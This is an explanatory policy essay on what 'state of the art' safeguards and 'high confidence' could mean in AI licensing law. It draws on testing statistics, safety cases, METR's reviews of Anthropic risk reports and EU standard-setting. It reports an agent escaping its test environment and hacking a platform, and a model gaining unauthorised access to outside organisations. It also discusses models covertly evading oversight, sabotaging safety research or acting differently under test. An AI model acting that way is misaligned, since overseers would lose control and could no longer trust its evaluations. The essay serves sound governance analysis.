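The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and does not appear to have published such guidance or a register since. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that the Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts had held its first meeting, but it did not interpret the phrase. The Commission has said that it prefers to start with technical "compliance dialogues" with providers and keep its formal powers in reserve. If the Office is developing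 a working interpretation, it is probably doing so in private conversations with a few companies. Other developers and outside researchers would find it hard to learn that interpretation, much as newcomers to London's AIM market could miss its unwritten minimum for public shareholdings.

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 may lead to a more public interpretation of "state of the art". An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the AI Office found the documents volunteered by the companies insufficient and sent the companies formal requests for information about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

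*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. If the Commission proceeds, it may have to decide whether the companies' evaluations reflected the state of the art, but it could also base a case on "adequate" cybersecurity without interpreting that phrase.

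### When the best available is not enough

Calling a safeguard "state of the art" compares it only with other safeguards, so it can be the best available and still be inadequate. The conversation monitor in the example is the best in its field, but someone who automates 10,000 similar attacks on it should expect about 40 to succeed. The ranking may also be uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that evidence on how well AI risk management works in the real world remains limited.

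A licence therefore needs a second requirement that doesn't depend on what other firms have achieved. The judges in the Kalkar case found one in the Atomic Energy Act, under which an accident had to be less likely the more harm it could do. The Code lets signatories proceed only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable, with a safety margin. It also requires them to elicit a model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could. The first half of the example clause is such a requirement, because the applicant must show that its model gives no substantial help, however poor other firms' safeguards are. Without it, the agency would have to license a model with the best safeguards in the industry even if those safeguards were inadequate.

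Another problem with common practice is that the firms under the duty also determine its content. If most developers decide, even without colluding, that conversation monitors are too expensive, monitors never become common practice and the law never requires them. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) found that, for most of the safety measures in a draft of the Code, at least five companies' documents contained relevant passages. This suggests that the draft stayed fairly close to what leading developers had already written down, though a passage in a policy doesn't prove that the company follows it.

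Firms can influence the meaning more directly in computer security. European laws require state-of-the-art security without explaining it in detail, as the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, noted in *What is "state of the art" in IT security?*, so the German industry association TeleTrusT wrote guidelines. Staff of CrowdStrike and Hornetsecurity, which sell security products, contributed to a later edition (Bartels, Barth and colleagues, 2023). Sellers benefit when the law requires more products, while the companies that have to buy them benefit from less demanding requirements.

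Germany also lets operators of critical infrastructure and their associations propose security standards for official approval. Schmitz warns that associations want approval for what they already consider best practice, which may fall short of the state of the art. BSI, the agency that approves the standards, says nobody can describe the state of the art conclusively for every case, and points to existing standards and to models that have worked in practice.

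Defining "state of the art" as the best proven safeguard gives the majority of developers less influence, because a single firm or university can raise the standard for everyone. But it can also discourage firms from sharing what they invent, since a developer that publishes a better safeguard may then have to use it permanently. Developers also have a legitimate reason for secrecy, because attackers could study a published filter to find its gaps. An agency that sees only public information may therefore unknowingly apply an outdated standard.

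The Code gives the AI Office a better view because signatories must report their safeguards and those safeguards' limits before they put a model on the market. The Office can then compare companies that cannot see each other's work. But it must protect their trade secrets, and it would be awkward to fault one developer for lacking a technique that the Office knows only from a rival's confidential report. Schmitz raises a similar problem with tools that a single vendor offers to competitors only on abusive terms, which arguably aren't "available". A register with restricted access would help only if rivals could learn enough from it to build an equivalent.

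The standard can also change after the authority has granted a licence. The Kalkar reactor had been meeting its licensing requirements when the Chernobyl disaster happened in 1986. According to Quimbee's *The Kalkar II Nuclear Power Plant Case*, the state's technology minister then ordered a new assessment of its safety plans before installation could finish. EU data protection law explicitly requires a company to take account of the state of the art both when it chooses how to process data and when it processes them. Signatories to the Code must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think something has seriously undermined them. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters suggested reviewing the chapter regularly, such as every two years, with AI Office guidance in between.

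The example clause doesn't say when safeguards must be state of the art. If the agency judges them only when it grants the licence, a developer could run an obsolete filter for years. If the duty continues after that, any improvement by a rival could immediately put existing licence holders in breach, so the agency would need to announce changes and allow time to adapt.

An AI company can update its safeguards much more easily than a reactor's owner can if the model runs on the company's own computers, where staff can replace a filter without retraining the model. But if the company has published the model's weights, it can't add a safeguard to copies that people have already downloaded. For those models, the agency has to judge before release whether the safeguards will hold against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

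## What "high confidence" can mean

The first half of the example clause requires the applicant to show "with high confidence" that its model gives no substantial help toward a mass-casualty weapon. "High confidence" could mean how probable the claim is, how good the evidence for it is, or a statistical property of a test. An applicant can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Someone who is 95 per cent confident in the first sense would accept odds of 19 to 1 that the claim is true. The second sense is what the economist John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), called the "weight" of evidence. An estimate with more evidence behind it changes less in response to new results. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 5,000 of 10,000 tosses, and a second has never been tossed. A sensible person would put the chance of heads at 50 per cent for both. If each coin then landed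 heads ten times in a row, that person would start to suspect that the second coin was biased but would hardly change their estimate for the first.

Statistical confidence describes a test procedure. If 300 attacks on a model all fail, a statistician can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 such attacks would succeed. If the true rate were 1 in 100 or higher, all 300 attacks would fail at most about 5 per cent of the time. This doesn't mean that the model is 95 per cent likely to be safe, since that also depends on how many of the models submitted for a licence are unsafe. In the invented figures below, 1,000 models are tested. Attacks never succeed against the safe ones and succeed 1 time in 100 against the unsafe ones.

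| Unsafe models among 1,000 applicants | Unsafe models that pass | Safe models that pass | Unsafe share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 990 | 0.05% |
| 500 | 25 | 500 | about 5% |
| 900 | 45 | 100 | 31% |

The test and its statistical confidence are the same in every row, but if most applicants are unsafe, nearly a third of the models that pass are unsafe.

### Two official vocabularies

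The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, distinguishes these meanings. Under its guidance note (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), report authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high. They use the two ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence, which is highest when the evidence is robust and agreement is high. If they can also estimate a probability, they express it on a separate scale of likelihood, where each phrase has a numerical range. The IPCC instructs authors not to treat confidence as a probability, and distinguishes it from statistical confidence.

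The IPCC's previous guidance, from 2005, defined "high confidence" as about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. The InterAcademy Council, which reviewed the IPCC's procedures in 2010, found that some authors had assigned high confidence to claims with little evidence. The term now refers to a judgement about evidence and agreement. Legislators who borrowed it from climate science would need to specify which definition they meant.

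American intelligence agencies similarly separate confidence from likelihood. The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 gives analysts seven bands of likelihood and uses confidence to describe how sound the basis for a judgement is. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could easily confuse "high confidence" with "likely". Agencies can also disagree about the strength of the same material. In a 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the previous year's presidential election, the CIA and the FBI had high confidence that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump's chances, while the National Security Agency had only moderate confidence.

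The two scales of likelihood give different numbers to the same phrases:

| Phrase | IPCC | Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Lowest band | 0–1% ("exceptionally unlikely") | 1–5% ("almost no chance") |

The largest risk that "very unlikely" can describe is twice as high on the intelligence scale as on the climate science scale. Neither scale was designed for the risks in the example clause. "Almost no chance" fairly describes a 1 per cent risk that a forecast is wrong. But if an agency licensed 40 models, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of helping someone carry out a mass-casualty attack, the chance of at least one such attack would be about 33 per cent.

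### How readers interpret the words

Sherman Kent, a historian who led the CIA's Office of National Estimates, discovered how differently people can interpret such words. In 1951 the office reported that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what that meant, the answer, as Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), was odds of about 65:35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20:80 to 80:20.

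That anecdote involved a small group, but later experiments found the same problem. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the IPCC intended. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also consult the IPCC's table, and others saw a numerical range inside each sentence. People tended to interpret the phrases as closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC meant, reading "very likely" as less likely and "very unlikely" as more likely. Their interpretations also varied with their politics and their views on climate change. Putting ranges inside the sentences brought the answers closer to the official meanings and to each other.

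Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) repeated the comparison in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*, using 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. People's estimates again leaned toward 50 per cent, and putting the numbers in the text again helped.

The intelligence scale does no better by itself. *Verbal Probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports an online experiment with 924 people that tested several ways of presenting Directive 203's numbers. On average, 32 per cent of interpretations matched the directive when readers saw no numbers, and 66 per cent did when the range appeared in brackets after each phrase. Putting the numbers in a table that readers could click to open, or in a note that appeared when they moved the mouse over the phrase, made little difference.

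A licensing agency that defines its terms in an appendix should therefore expect most people to ignore the definitions. The experiments mostly tested members of the public, and an agency's staff would have more training and more reason to look up definitions, but Kent's colleagues were professionals too. The experiments also concern likelihood terms, for which there are correct numerical answers. The IPCC's current definition of "high confidence" has no number, so nobody can score a reader's interpretation of it.

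### How many tests it takes

Suppose the agency avoids words and asks for a test result. It wants 95 per cent statistical confidence that attacks on the model succeed less than once in a million attempts. Let p be the probability that any one attack succeeds, and assume that the result of one attack has no bearing on the next. The chance that all n attacks fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

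> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
>
> n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
>
> p ≈ 3 ÷ n, because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If none of 300 attacks succeeds, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million attacks with no successes, or about 4.7 million in all if one succeeds. Raising the confidence to 99 per cent increases the 3 million to only about 4.6 million, whereas showing a tenfold lower failure rate always takes ten times as many attacks.

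The conversation monitor from the invented case about "state of the art" safeguards let through 4 of 1,000 attacks. The same kind of calculation gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 0.9 per cent on its failure rate, so 10,000 similar attacks might succeed 90 times instead of the expected 40.

A large developer can afford to run 3 million automated prompts on a chatbot. Other tests are harder to repeat at that scale. If the agency wants to know whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, each trial may take a person several weeks, and a clean result from 300 people would show only that the rate was below 1 per cent.

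The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, which they seldom are in AI tests. Suppose the developer writes 1,000 attack scripts and has a program reword each one 3,000 times, for a total of 3 million trials. Versions of the same script tend to succeed or fail together. The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of versions per script and r is the correlation between their results. Even if r is only 0.1, the 3 million trials are equivalent to about 10,000 independent ones. The upper bound is then roughly 3 in 10,000, about 300 times higher than it would be if all 3 million trials were independent.

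The assumption that the trials resemble real use is even shakier. Attackers look for prompts that work, rather than choosing them at random, and share them, so a method that succeeds in one test out of 3 million could become the method everyone uses. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the plan for a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA, points out that a test can establish that a safety problem exists, but a clean result gives "very little confidence" about ways of prompting that nobody tried. Users can also build software that calls the model repeatedly and feeds its answers back to it, and there are far more of these arrangements than single prompts. Skilled human attackers are more inventive than a fixed list of questions, but they can't try everything either. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test.

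### Why testing can't support extreme claims

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) addressed this argument for ordinary software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They considered what someone who starts out knowing almost nothing about a program should believe after it has run for t hours without failing. Under a standard model of that ignorance, the probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is t ÷ (t + s). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000, and about 1 chance in 1,000 of surviving the next million. Anyone confident that it will survive the million hours must have had strong reasons to think so before the test. Littlewood and Strigini examined the likely reasons, such as a careful development process, a good record with similar products and mathematical proof,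 and concluded that they fell well short of supporting the most extreme claims.

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A typical target for critical aircraft systems is one failure in a billion hours. Even a single run of that length would take about 114,000 years, and dividing the hours among a thousand copies running in parallel would still take more than a century.

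Butler and Finelli also rejected a popular shortcut, in which several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote. If each version rarely fails and the failures are independent, most of the versions are very unlikely to fail together. Knight and Leveson (1986) had tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of one program, written by students at two American universities. Across a million test cases, the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli added that confirming independence at extreme levels of reliability would require the impossibly long tests that the shortcut was meant to avoid.

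AI developers who stack safeguards face the same difficulty. Suppose refusal training and a message filter each let 1 attack in 1,000 through. A developer can multiply the two rates and claim one in a million only if the safeguards fail independently, and a cleverly disguised dangerous question may well get past both. If half the attacks that beat the training also beat the filter, the combined rate is 1 in 2,000.

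High confidence in modest claims is still possible. Testing can show that a particular kind of attack succeeds against a model less than once in 10,000 tries. Whether that is enough depends on how many people will attack the model and how much harm one successful attack could do.

### What a safety case adds

A safety case lets the applicant bring in other evidence. For the example clause, the developer might argue that it removed the most dangerous biology papers from the training data, that experts tried hard to draw out the missing knowledge and failed, and that the safeguards would stop most users even if some knowledge remained. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments available to AI developers into four kinds. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent it from causing one, or that it could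 cause one but is trustworthy enough not to. For very advanced systems, the developer might instead rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved credible.

Confidence in a conclusion depends on how the argument is structured as well as on how strong its parts are. If a conclusion needs three claims to be true and each is independently 95 per cent likely, the chance that all three hold is about 86 per cent. If any one of several independent arguments would be enough, each additional argument raises confidence. Two such arguments that each have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong have a 1 per cent chance of both being wrong. But if both assume that the testers drew out the model's full abilities, and there is a 5 per cent chance that they didn't, the doubt can't fall below 5 per cent, however many more arguments rely on the same assumption.

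Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) generalised this point in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper on risks with tiny probabilities and enormous stakes. One of their examples was the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. When a scientist calculates that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, that figure applies only if the calculation is sound. The full probability is:

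> P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if the argument is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the estimated risk in a safety case is one in a million, but reviewers think there is a 5 per cent chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and the risk would be 1 per cent if there were one. The total risk is about 1 in 2,000, almost all of it from the possible mistake. Further tests that reduced the original estimate to one in a billion would barely change the total. The developer would do better to pay hostile reviewers to look for the mistake.

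An applicant could object that this reasoning would let an agency refuse anything, because anyone can imagine an unknown flaw. The 5 per cent in this example is a guess, but an agency could replace it with a record of how often earlier safety cases contained serious errors. That is a good reason to keep safety cases and review them later. Until such a record exists, an agency can learn more about the developer's calculation than about the model from a claim of one in a million.

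Dalrymple's programme tries to replace testing samples with proof. AI systems help experts build a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and define what counts as safe in it. Another system then searches for a proof that the probability of harm stays below a limit for every plausible starting condition, and a separate, mathematically verified program checks the proof. This would remove the problem of untested cases within the model, but the model might still describe the world incorrectly, so Dalrymple wants teams of people to audit it. Such a model is much easier to imagine for a power grid than for everything a stranger might do with advice about chemistry.

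### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed several risk assessments by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The reviews made it clearer how these distinctions apply to a real AI developer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers three kinds of catastrophic risk, including misalignment, which is roughly the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, for example by sabotaging safety research inside the company.

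The misalignment section is close to a safety case. It makes eight main claims, some with supporting claims, and grades them in words. One is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour widely, and unnoticed by the company, is "very unlikely". Of the four claims supporting it, two are that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely".

A conclusion can be stronger than each argument for it, but only if the arguments are largely independent. Here they share the important premise that the models are unlikely to be good at secretly evading oversight. Given that premise, the absence of observed sabotage is good evidence that there isn't any, but several lines of argument weaken together if the premise is false. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its analysis that the models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes.

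Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess in October was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

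Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the risk report, so better evidence may have existed elsewhere at Anthropic. The company could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

METR had split its verdict in the same way before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a February report in which Anthropic claimed there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Opus 4.6, or a weaker one, automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's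 release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

An agency that decides before release could not have used that last piece of evidence. It would have had the survey, whatever tests it could run in time, and a conclusion that later looked right.

Greater access helps, but it doesn't remove all uncertainty. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were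 very unsure what it showed. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors, so outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind the conclusion.

### A best guess or a demonstration

If the October review had been a determination under a licence, the result would have depended on the meaning of "high confidence". Anthropic would have passed if the phrase only requires experts to think that the risk is probably low, but failed if it requires evidence that would convince a sceptic, even though the reviewers agreed with the company's conclusion. The verb "shows" in the example clause and the burden of proof in licensing both favour the stricter reading.

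Refusing a licence on those grounds faces a serious objection. If the agency's best estimate of the risk is 1 per cent, the expected harm is the same whether that estimate comes from a thousand experiments or a hunch. On this view, the agency should act on the estimate regardless of how much evidence supports it, because otherwise it will keep useful models off the market without reducing the expected harm.

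That would be reasonable for a single decision that nobody could postpone, but a licensing agency can ask for more tests, and these are likely to change an estimate that has little evidence behind it. If a reassuring guess is enough, the developer also has little reason to run an experiment that might produce bad news. A further problem with METR's best guess is that limited ability is reassuring only for current models. The next model may be more capable, and the agency would then have to rely on the safeguards and alignment training in which METR had less confidence.

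A strict reading of "high confidence" could also turn a licence requirement into a moratorium on very capable models, as would reading "state of the art" to mean the scientific frontier. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI might try to escape human control. Cotra calls companies' current claims too imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly, and thinks the field needs far more published evidence before it can have useful safety standards. If Cotra is right, no developer could demonstrate with high confidence that a very capable model is under control, so none could get a licence that required it.

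An agency could instead permit more when the evidence is stronger. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes something similar for companies' own safety policies, with developers choosing safety measures partly according to how much confidence their safety cases justify. Under the example clause, a developer with a plausible but thin case might get permission to serve a few hundred vetted customers, with monitoring and a date for review. Their use would supply some of the evidence that the first application lacked. But vetted customers are unlikely to attack the model as hard as a determined weapon builder would, so a trial without incidents would still be weak evidence about the worst case. And if someone stole a copy of the model during the trial, the agency couldn't limit how many people used it.

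## How expert bodies write general guidance

An agency can ask an expert body to write guidance on what "high confidence" means, so that every applicant knows in advance what evidence to bring. If the agency instead worked out the meaning separately for each applicant, later applicants would have to infer it from decisions about other companies' models. Most guidance goes through similar stages, whether it concerns AI models or power stations, but its legal force varies widely.

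### From mandate to revision

The work begins with a legal mandate. For the example clause, the statute or the agency would name the expert body, the terms it should interpret and a deadline. The wording of the mandate can affect the guidance, because a body told to list the tests that rule out "substantial" help may feel unable to answer that no current test can do so.

The agency then appoints either independent members who speak only for themselves or representatives of companies, governments and campaign groups. An independent panel needs strict conflict-of-interest rules, such as a ban on working for a developer. Nearly everyone in a representative group has an interest, so outsiders need to know who each member works for and whether any side dominates.

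The members gather evidence, much of which the regulated companies hold, and someone writes a draft. The drafter usually has more influence than the commenters, who react to wording that already exists. After one or more rounds of comments, an authority adopts the text or sends it back. Adoption gives the guidance its legal effect and makes a public official answerable for it. The body later revises the text if it has the duty and the money to do so.

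Suppose the guidance on "substantial" describes a trial in which novices attempt a laboratory task with the model's help. The legal effect of that guidance could take any of these forms:

- **Advice.** The developer may ignore the trial, and the agency may refuse a developer that ran it and got a good result.
- **A presumption of compliance.** The agency has to accept a good result from the trial unless it has grounds to challenge it. A developer may use another method, but must then prove that the method is adequate.
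- **A binding conclusion.** A developer that doesn't run the trial gets no licence, unless the law allows an exception.

A presumption relieves the applicant of much of its burden of proof. If the trial misses an important danger, an agency bound by a presumption has to overturn its own guidance before it can ask for more evidence, whereas an agency that treated the guidance as advice can ask right away.

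### The Seville process

The European Union has long used binding guidance in heavy industry. Its Industrial Emissions Directive covers about 50,000 installations, including power stations, steelworks and large pig farms. Each needs a permit based on the "best available techniques". The directive defines "best" as most effective at protecting the environment as a whole, and "available" as usable by the industry at a viable cost. These definitions don't specify how much pollution a plant may emit.

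A bureau in Seville, part of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, seeks an answer one industry at a time by convening a technical working group of officials from member states, industry representatives, environmental groups and Commission staff. The Centre's *Science at the heart of EU Policy* describes the group's work as an "extensive, inclusive and transparent exchange of information".

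The group first agrees what to study. The European IPPC Bureau's *Conclusions of the kick-off meeting* (2013), which records the waste treatment group's meeting that November, begins with definitions, the activities to cover and the overlap with other laws. Plants then fill in questionnaires about their emissions, equipment and monitoring. The bureau's staff compare the results, work out which techniques the cleanest plants use, and draft conclusions that give a range of emission levels that plants using those techniques achieve. The members, who have no formula for setting the range, argue over the data, send written comments and go through the text at a final meeting.

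The bureau looks for consensus rather than a majority. Members who still disagree can record a "split view" if they support it with technical or economic evidence, and the final document reports their position. A wider forum of governments, industry and environmental groups then gives its opinion publicly. After that, national governments vote and the Commission adopts the conclusions.

Only the shorter conclusions are binding, while the full reference document, which can run to hundreds of pages, remains a source of information. Authorities must set permit limits that keep emissions within the ranges in the conclusions during normal operation, and they have four years to bring existing plants into line. They can grant an exception if a plant's location or technical characteristics would make the cost of compliance disproportionate to the environmental benefit, but they must give reasons.

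The conclusions for large power stations, published in 2017, show how specific the result can be. These are the yearly averages for plants that burn pulverised hard coal and have a heat input of at least 300 megawatts, per cubic metre of flue gas:

| Pollutant | New plants | Existing plants |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 65–85 mg | 65–150 mg |
| Sulphur dioxide | 10–75 mg | 10–130 mg |
| Mercury | less than 1–2 µg | less than 1–4 µg |

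The directive had set a limit of 200 milligrams of nitrogen oxides for existing coal plants of this size. The working group cut the permitted level by at least a quarter without changing the phrase "best available techniques".

Expert groups took years to write the guidance. The group on power stations first met in October 2011, the Commission published the conclusions in August 2017, and existing plants had until August 2021 to comply. The waste-treatment review took almost five years from its first meeting to publication. The German industry federation BDI, whose members have to supply much of the data, also describes the process as long and laborious.

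Environmental groups complain instead about industry's influence. In 2015 Greenpeace counted 352 people in the working group on power stations and found that 183 worked for the companies being regulated or for their lobby groups. The companies had good reason to take part, since they run the plants and know what the equipment can do. But they could also choose which difficulties to emphasise, and few environmental groups could afford enough engineers to check.

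Germany and Poland, which both burned a lot of coal, voted against the final conclusions because they considered them too strict, so the headcount doesn't prove that industry controlled the outcome. Industry may have had more effect on the width of the ranges. An existing plant complies whether it emits 65 or 150 milligrams of nitrogen oxides, and most authorities set their limits at or near the lenient end. Under a 2024 amendment to the directive, authorities must consider the whole range and set the strictest limit the plant can achieve.

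Under that amendment, the evidence still comes from working plants, so the method favours techniques already in use. The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups, wanted a more forward-looking approach. Its *Proposals for an EU BREF Process fit for the 2050 goals* (2024) argued that the process should adapt to the EU's aims of climate neutrality and zero pollution.

An AI agency could copy the questionnaires, the recorded disagreements and the binding ranges, but not the timetable. Coal plants last for decades, so conclusions that take six years to write still apply to most of the plants that supplied the data. AI guidance that took six years and was finished at the end of 2026 would have been started before ChatGPT existed.

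### Writing the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI took less than a year to write. The AI Act required the AI Office to help draw up codes explaining the duties of companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and set a deadline of 2 May 2025. The Office appointed 13 independent experts to chair and vice-chair four working groups. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, governments and civil society signed up, and the first meeting took place online on 30 September 2024.

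The chairs wrote the text and the participants commented on it, whereas the Seville groups negotiate theirs. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, and allowed only about two weeks for comments on the first. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, about two months late. The Commission and the member states' AI Board endorsed it as adequate three weeks later.

This arrangement let the chairs work quickly, but it made access to them valuable. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that the chairs held separate workshops with the companies that make the models, while other participants mostly attended large online meetings. The chairs had a practical reason to consult those companies, because they knew which tests were feasible. But only a developer could say what a proposed measure would cost it, and other participants had little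 chance to challenge the answer.

One dispute was about which risks every developer must assess. The second draft made large-scale illegal discrimination one of them, but the third moved it to an optional list. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the change weakened protection for fundamental rights. The final list has four compulsory risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, which could include discrimination, but they have more say over whether to examine it.

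The Code doesn't bind companies that reject it. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies still have to obey the Act.

The Code does not give even its signatories a presumption of compliance. The Act originally let the Commission approve a code by a formal legal act and give it general validity across the EU. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed that power. According to its preamble, codes have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Companies can still rely on a code that the authorities have found adequate, but the Code is closer to advice than its detailed text suggests.

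The drafters wanted the AI Office to issue guidance between reviews of the Code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) already interprets the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. The Code divides this work into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The report considers the provision's ordinary meaning, the surrounding law and the provision's purpose, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns the result into a checklist.

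That commitment is among the easier parts of the Code to interpret, because banks and other industries have long divided responsibility for risk. The AI Office has also published a workshop report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, on the qualifications and independence of outside testers. Neither subject requires anyone to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable.

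### Technical standards that arrive late

A technical standard can give companies a presumption of conformity, which the Code does not. Since 1985 the EU has often written only "essential requirements" into its product laws and left the detail to standards bodies. The Commission requests a standard, a private standards body writes it, and the Commission checks the result. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, products that follow the standard are presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

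In 2021, two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) to write standards for AI. It works mainly on what the AI Act calls high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Makers of frontier models therefore rely on the Code for now, but JTC 21 is an example of what can happen when a law depends on unfinished guidance.

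The Commission asked for the standards in 2023 and wanted them by August 2025. In February 2025, a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together, the Commission told the European Ombudsman. In April, CEN and CENELEC said the work would continue into 2026, partly to "ensure consensus from the European stakeholders" (Euronews, 2025).

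The officials used a checklist that the Commission and the standards bodies had agreed on. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, have reproducible tests, and not reinterpret the law. It should also set requirements for the product rather than for the company's competence or resources. These criteria are hard for an AI standard to meet. Two laboratories can measure the strength of a steel beam and get the same answer, but they may disagree about whether a recruitment system is fair.

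The Commission also considered using ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI within an organisation, to meet the Act's quality-management requirement. It rejected the standard, whose concept of "risk" differed fundamentally from the Act's and whose aims were also different. A company could therefore follow the standard without fulfilling the Act's purpose.

In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to speed up the development of standards (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The boards cut the number of stages before publication and gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller group. According to the law firm CMS, some committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

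The first finished standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, it covers a company's quality-management system and gained legal effect on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as part of a broader suite. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that several of the other standards may not be ready until April 2027, and that the Commission is drafting interim guidelines in case they are late again.

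By then the delay had changed the law. The main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products. The Commission proposed to start them only after it had confirmed that standards or other support were available, with final deadlines in case that never happened. According to CMS, companies would then have had 6 or 12 months to comply, depending on the type of system. The EU's 2026 regulation removed that condition and made the final deadlines the starting dates. Rules for uses such as recruitment now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and rules for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

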